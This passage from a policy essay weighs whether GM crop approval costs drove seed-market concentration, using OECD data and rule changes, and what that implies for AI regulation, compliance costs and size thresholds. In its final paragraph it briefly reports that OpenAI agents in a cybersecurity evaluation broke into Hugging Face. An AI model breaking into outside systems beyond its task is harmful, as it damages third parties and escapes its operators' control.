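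The brief also describes the industry as "highly concentrated with formidable market entry barriers" and, citing USDA economists, names biotechnology and expanded intellectual property rights as two key drivers of that concentration. It doesn't mention the cost of GM approval, though that omission means little in a patent case. Inari works with gene editing, which American regulators have treated more lightly than GM crops, yet it has still ended up in court over access to seed.

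Approval costs may matter more once a patent runs out. Patents on traits last 20 years, and some early ones have expired. But someone must still keep a trait's approvals current at home and in export markets, or farmers can no longer plant or sell the crop there. A company that wanted to sell a cheap generic version would have to take over that work or persuade the original owner to continue it. MacDonald and colleagues think it is unclear whether generic traits will become widely available.

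### Other reasons to merge

A gene for insect resistance is worth little in a plant that yields badly, so the owner of a good trait needs elite seed lines to put it in, as well as a sales force that farmers trust. Fuglie and MacDonald describe companies with promising traits buying or merging with companies that had both. This need explains Monsanto's purchases in the 1990s better than approval costs do, and it would have been just as strong if approval had been free.

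Research has its own economies of scale. The seven largest seed companies and their predecessors raised their spending on crop research from under $2 billion in 1990 to more than $7 billion in 2014, while keeping it at about a tenth of their revenue. A newcomer has to compete with that spending regardless of what regulators do.

Pesticide sales gave large firms another advantage. Monsanto sold both glyphosate, under the name Roundup, and soybeans that tolerated it. Bayer did the same with another herbicide, Liberty. A company that sells both the herbicide and the seed earns money twice from one trait, which a small seed breeder can't do. The 2017 and 2018 mergers followed this logic by joining firms that sold mostly chemicals with firms that sold mostly seeds and traits. Bayer and Dow made nearly 80% of their farm revenue from chemicals, while Monsanto and DuPont made about 70% of theirs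 from seeds and traits.

Finally, governments could have blocked these deals but mostly didn't. American and European authorities approved the big mergers on condition that the companies sold some businesses. Bayer, for example, had to sell its soybean, canola and vegetable seed businesses to BASF. MacDonald and colleagues cite the economist John Kwoka's argument that American agencies this century have usually opposed mergers that leave one or two significant rivals, but have seldom opposed those that reduce six rivals to five or five to four.

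Antitrust conditions on mergers could change a seed market considerably. When Monsanto bought Delta & Pine Land in 2007, the Justice Department required it to let seed companies combine its cotton traits with those of competitors. Until then, Monsanto had supplied almost all the GM technology in American cotton. By 2014, varieties that mixed traits from different companies covered about 35% of the cotton area, a change that had nothing to do with the approval system.

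### Seed markets without GM crops

If approval costs were the main cause of concentration, markets without GM crops should have stayed much less concentrated. *New evidence on market concentration*, a chapter in a 2018 study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has the best data. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a market of 100 equal firms.

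The American maize seed market had a concentration score of 2,614 in 2016. The median score was 2,071 among the 21 European countries in the data other than Spain and Portugal, the two where farmers grow some GM maize. Five of the 21 had more concentrated markets than the United States, including Italy at 3,242 and Denmark at 4,688.

Nobody sells GM sunflowers, yet the four largest firms held between 77% and 99% of the sunflower seed market in each of the 11 countries the OECD examined. In Germany, two firms had about 90% of the market for sugar beet seed. Sunflowers and sugar beet, like maize, are mostly grown from hybrid seed, which farmers must buy again every year. The market for wheat seed, which farmers in many countries still save from their own harvest, was usually much less concentrated.

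The OECD had no sales data for vegetables, so it counted the European breeders' rights granted to each company. The top four applicants had about 73% of the rights in tomatoes, 80% in lettuce, and around 95% in cucumbers and carrots. These figures suggest that a few companies dominate vegetable breeding too, though they are not market shares, since some protected varieties sell far better than others. When American antitrust officials reviewed the Bayer-Monsanto merger, they also found only a few sellers of carrot, cucumber, onion, tomato and watermelon seed. The companies had improved all of these crops by conventional breeding.

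So approval costs can't be the whole cause, though they may still be part of it. The OECD ran a regression on 91 markets that allowed for differences between crops and between countries. Markets with GM crops scored about 530 points higher on concentration, with a standard error of 410. The OECD rightly reports no clear effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −300 to +1,360, so the data are consistent with GM technology making no difference or a large one. Even a clear effect would have reflected patents and expensive research as well as approval costs.

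Rapeseed, known in Canada as canola, is the comparison that best supports the warning. Nearly all Canadian canola is GM, and the Canadian market scored 3,475 for concentration, higher than 14 of the 15 European markets in the data. Two German breeders, NPZ and DSV, are strong across Europe but were not significant sellers in Canada. Something about the Canadian market seems to keep out competent medium-sized firms. Approval costs could be the reason, but so could Bayer's control of the technology. About two-thirds of Canadian canola carried Bayer's herbicide-tolerance trait in 2014, and breeders can also use that trait to produce hybrid seed.

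The OECD's policy advice reflects this uncertainty. The summary of its full study, *Concentration in Seed Markets*, recommends making genetic resources and patented material easier to obtain and supporting research, as well as avoiding unnecessary regulatory barriers.

### What happened when governments relaxed the rules

A better test is to change the rules and see who turns up. Several governments have done something like this for gene-edited crops.

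Argentina was the first country to set rules for gene-edited plants. Since 2015 its regulators have decided case by case whether a gene-edited plant counts as GM, and they exempt it if it contains no new combination of genetic material. Smaller companies and public institutes have submitted most of the gene-edited products, whereas foreign multinationals hold 90% of the country's GM approvals. The warning predicts this difference. However, developers can ask for a decision while a product is still at the design stage, so the Argentine figures compare early plans for gene-edited products with finished GM crops, and some of the small developers may never sell anything.

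The United States tried a broader change with the USDA's 2020 rule, which covered GM plants as well. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology reports that the department received an average of 4.5 requests for review a year from 1992 to 2022, and 43 in 2023. Easier rules evidently brought in more applications, though a request under the new system required much less work than an old petition. These figures don't separate large developers from small ones.

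The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) separates large companies from smaller developers, but only under the old procedure. Large companies submitted about 77% of petitions for GM plants in 2015–2020 and in 2025, after a court ruling in December 2024 had restored that procedure. The institute concludes that the old procedure effectively screens out smaller developers. To support that, it would need to show that large companies had a lower share under the relaxed rule. Without that comparison, the figure shows that large companies dominate, though others submitted nearly a quarter of the petitions.

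In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops fell under GM law. According to the Breakthrough Institute, more than a third of the companies working on such crops then reduced or stopped their research, and the largest moved their projects to markets with looser rules. Strict rules clearly discouraged investment. Being able to move probably favoured multinationals, although the institute doesn't break down the withdrawals by company size.

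The EU reversed course in 2026 with a law that will apply from mid-2028. Plants with small edits that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding will no longer need the full GM assessment. Plants with more complex edits will still need it, as will any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or kill insects. Ordinary GM crops stay under the old rules. If approval costs have been keeping small European breeders out, more of them should start selling edited crops in the 2030s.

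Even that result would be hard to interpret. Gene editing is cheaper than older genetic engineering, so more small developers could afford it under any rules, and different companies and universities hold the key patents. The EU may change access to patents at the same time. According to *The Perils of Overprotecting Genetically Modified Plants*, in Georgetown Law Technology Review, the version of the law that member states' representatives endorsed in December 2025 dropped a proposed ban on patents but included a request for public declarations of willingness to license exempted plants on fair terms.

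The cleanest test would be to relax the rules for ordinary GM crops and change nothing else. The 2020 US rule came closest, but it lasted about four years, far less time than a new trait takes to reach the market.

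## Does the case carry over to AI?

GM crops come up fairly often in debates about AI, but hardly anyone besides Bailey uses them to argue that regulation entrenches incumbents. Most writers who cite them make a point about lost benefits, public trust or protest. Those who warn that regulation will protect the big AI companies from competition mostly cite other industries.

### One history, several lessons

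The economist John Cochrane makes the argument closest to Bailey's. His essay in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* argues against regulating AI before anyone has experience of its harms. In a passage that Sooran quotes in *Cochrane's Law*, he says that vague fears led Europe to nearly ban GM crops, and that regulators were worrying about the wrong thing: "Manipulated viruses, not GMO corn, were the biological danger." That comparison relies on his near-certainty that Covid-19 came from an engineered virus, a claim scientists still dispute. He also credits vitamin A rice with saving the eyesight of millions, though farmers have hardly grown it.

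Elsewhere in the essay, Cochrane accuses big technology companies of using safety fears to crush start-ups and open-source developers. His evidence for such behaviour comes from the telephone, airline, radio and trucking industries, not the seed industry. In a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, he again treats GM crops as a benefit that Europe gave up, but his example of an industry that asks for rules and gains from them is banking.

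Claire Cummings, an environmental lawyer, draws the opposite lesson in *The Illusion of Control*. She argues that Monsanto got the weak rules it wanted in 1986 and that AI companies are now getting the same treatment: no new laws, largely voluntary review, and a government that knows only what companies choose to tell it. She says Vice President Bush and four Monsanto executives devised the Coordinated Framework together, although Reagan had already approved it by the time they met.

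Other writers focus less on the companies. Andrew Grotto, in *Genetically Modified Organisms*, compares how policymakers reacted to two technologies that promised a great deal and also featured in stories about science run amok. Some people who want a pause in AI development see the European protests of the 1990s as a model, because small groups of activists helped turn the public, supermarkets and then governments against GM food. In The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI*, two authors with business backgrounds recommend the restraint that American politicians showed towards medical biotechnology.

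*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, bases its lessons on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering, and on the later dispute over editing human embryos. Vermeer classes genetic engineering as a field without high barriers to competing in development. This doesn't contradict Bailey, because Vermeer is describing research in the 1970s, before anyone had to get a GM crop approved. But the difference between them shows how much the lesson depends on which part of biotechnology a writer picks.

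Writers who do make the argument about incumbents have plenty of other examples:

- Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, uses drones. Amazon and Alphabet can bear the cost of seeking permission to fly beyond the operator's sight more easily than a start-up can.
- R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, which the Washington Examiner also published, uses the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, on the grounds that big banks could afford compliance departments and small ones couldn't.
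- In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the commentator Erick Erickson uses the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline.

The airline case is a clearer example of exclusion than GM crops, because the board decided directly who could enter the market. GM crops are a better comparison if the worry is the cost of safety tests.

### The 2026 dispute over capture

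The argument became much more heated in September 2026. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, and that OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards nine days later. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff had already proposed a bill that would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption so they could share information about threats.

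Critics on the right and the left accused the AI companies of writing rules to suit themselves. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business created these rules and so doesn't need to take them over later. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

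Amodei had answered an earlier version of this charge in October 2025. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California law, SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The first point is stronger, because a company that wanted to burden its small rivals would have had good reason to oppose the exemption. But support for one state law doesn't establish what the companies want from the federal government. Monsanto's requests changed with its needs, and an AI company's motives could be just as mixed.

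Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, makes a different accusation in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), that the companies are trying to escape the law that already applies to them. She says they want an exemption from the ban on collusion, a new federal agency to license large models, and an act of Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. She would rather strengthen liability, whistleblower protections and state enforcement, and add safety laws, because a company can more easily control one new regulator than fifty attorneys general and the courts.

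Chisholm also prefers existing law, though he is much more worried about overregulation than Teachout is. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, disagree with both. They compare old statutes applied to new technologies to the hasty patches that programmers leave in software, and they want a new expert agency. The GM case gives them some support, because the Coordinated Framework was such a patch and it let developers avoid USDA review by using a gene gun.

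Waiting also carries a political risk. Callander (2025) describes in *Regulating AI* a race between policymakers and a new interest group whose political standing grows with the industry. If that is right, lawmakers who follow Cochrane's advice to wait for experience would face a much stronger lobby when they act.

### Permission or disclosure?

A company can't sell a GM crop until regulators clear it. Most of the AI laws now on the books don't work that way.

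| Law | Who bears the main duties | What they must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined by a similar revenue test after amendments in 2026 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
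| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers of any size, with some relief for small firms | Show that a system meets the rules before selling it | The EU is delaying the start |

A developer covered by either state law can release a model without getting approval first. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are closer to GM crop approval, but for most of these uses the provider checks its own system.

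The federal government came closer to the GM model in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order setting up a testing programme for frontier models (the most capable ones). He presented the programme as voluntary, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it was a licensing system in practice. The administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. Nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to satisfy the government. The restrictions on Fable didn't last, and Anthropic made a later version, Fable 5.2, generally available in November. Miller and Conko complained that the FDA's GM food reviews were "voluntary in name only", and their complaint would fit the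 June arrangement well.

An undefined requirement may be worse for small firms than an expensive one, because a large company can call the White House and a start-up probably can't. So Bailey's warning has some force against the June arrangement and the licensing agency that Teachout says the companies want, but much less against SB 53.

Delay works differently in the two industries, however. Cochrane says that an AI model has a half-life of about six months. If its value really halves that quickly, waiting three months for permission costs a developer

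1 − 2^(−3/6) ≈ 29%

of that value. That is a severe penalty, but when only the most capable models need permission, the companies in the lead pay it first, and smaller rivals get three months to catch up. The rivals lose that advantage if they must then wait for permission themselves when they reach the same level.

### Per product or per company?

GM developers pay for approval of each new event in each major market. The AI laws combine company-wide requirements with requirements for each product. SB 53 requires a developer to write one safety framework for the whole company and a shorter report for each new frontier model. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to have one quality management system and to assess each product.

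In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating large companies instead of individual models or uses. They note that rules on uses can be just as burdensome as rules on models, because customers who have to do the paperwork may decide not to adopt AI at all. Rules on uses also affect many more firms, since they estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers, while thousands of companies build products on those developers' models.

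These companies are roughly like Americot, the small cotton breeder that grew by licensing other firms' traits. A start-up can license a model that somebody else has tested without being subject to the frontier rules itself. But if its product counts as high-risk, it has to do its own assessment. It is then more like the Arctic apple's developer, which went back to the USDA for each new variety.

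### What compliance adds to the cost of entry

Approval added $35.1 million, or about 35%, to the $100.9 million in other costs for the GM traits in the 2011 industry survey. No comparable survey exists for AI, so a comparison has to use rough figures. FEE, a libertarian education group that opposes the EU AI Act, says the Act requires quality management systems costing up to €330,000 and annual audits at €23,000 per model. FEE presents these as burdens on start-ups in general, but the quality management duty applies only to high-risk systems, and most providers of those can assess themselves instead of hiring an auditor. The total of €353,000 is therefore a high estimate for one product in its first year.

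Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The other costs in the AI rows below are assumptions chosen to show the scale.

| Developer | Compliance | Other costs | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM trait, 2011 survey | $35.1 million | $100.9 million | 35% |
| Small firm, one high-risk product | €353,000 | €1 million | 35% |
| Larger start-up, one high-risk product | €353,000 | €10 million | 3.5% |
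| Frontier developer, FEE's figures | €353,000 | €1 billion | 0.04% |
| Frontier developer, 100 times FEE's figures | €35.3 million | €1 billion | 3.5% |

A frontier developer's duties are different and surely cost more than FEE's figures, since they involve specialist staff and extensive testing. But even if they cost a hundred times as much, the burden relative to other costs would be a tenth of that for GM crops. The developer would have to spend about €350 million on compliance for every €1 billion of other costs to match the seed industry's ratio. A small firm with a €1 million product would reach that ratio on FEE's figures alone.

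Compliance costs therefore do the least damage in the market that Bailey was worried about. Someone who wants to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic needs a billion dollars with or without the rules. The costs are a bigger problem for a small newcomer selling, say, recruitment software, because its other costs are low enough for €353,000 to matter.

Frontier AI was also concentrated before most of these rules applied. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) describes a highly innovative industry with only a few players, and warns that attempts to break up market power could raise prices in the long run. R Street's article attributes the concentration to specialised chips, data, economies of scale and the difficulty of switching suppliers. According to *Coopting Disruption* (2024), big technology companies stay dominant by investing in start-ups, controlling their access to resources, buying those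 that become a threat, and seeking regulation that makes it harder for start-ups to compete. Regulation is one of these four methods, much as approval costs were one factor in seed industry consolidation, along with patents and mergers.

### Can size thresholds protect small developers?

The GM approval system has no size threshold, so a university with one virus-resistant fruit goes through the same agencies as Monsanto. The American state AI laws do have one, which is probably the biggest difference between the two cases. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is an example of what can happen without a threshold.

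The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and applies to firms of nearly every size. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% soon afterwards. The sites tended to drop smaller suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of that change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found a larger effect on Google's app store, where about a third of apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Apps didn't need government approval to launch, so rules can hurt small firms even when they don't require permission in advance.

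Supporters of thresholds still have to explain why they would last, and there are several ways in which they might not.

Computing gets cheaper over time. Jaokar's *Regulatory Capture* quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch." If a training run that costs $100 million today gets 30% cheaper every year, it will cost $2.8 million in ten years, and a threshold set only in computing operations will then apply to ordinary firms. A revenue test largely avoids this problem. SB 53 uses both tests for its main duties, but a small developer that passes 10²⁶ operations must still publish reports on its models and report serious incidents.

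**Lawmakers can lower the threshold.** Ng also expects reporting duties to grow. California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change SB 53's definitions. Pressure to lower the threshold would be greatest after a small company's model did serious damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a reason to expect capable models below the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly used too little computing to fall under SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers can also raise thresholds, as Congress did in 2018 when it moved the main size threshold in the Dodd-Frank banking law from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.

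**Legal duties spread through contracts.** A hospital or bank that has to document its AI will ask its suppliers, large and small, for the documents. A start-up may then face most of the cost of complying with a law that formally exempts it.

**Open-weight developers have less control.** These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run and alter it. They can't monitor the copies or take them back. A rule that made developers answer for what others did with their models would be much harder on them than on a company of the same size that sells access through its own servers.

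The last two problems would worry me more if the laws required approval, because a disclosure is easier to copy from one customer to the next than a set of feeding trials.

### Different risks

Regulators have approved GM crops for three decades, and no one has substantiated any harm to people's health from eating them. Bailey can therefore argue that the public got little in return for the cost of caution. But officials in 1986 didn't have that record, and testing did catch at least one problem. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer abandoned a soybean containing a Brazil nut gene after tests showed that it could set off nut allergies.

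AI has already caused security incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that prevented such incidents could be worth having even if it made the market somewhat more concentrated. A size threshold that exempted smaller developers would still have covered OpenAI, which is one of the largest.
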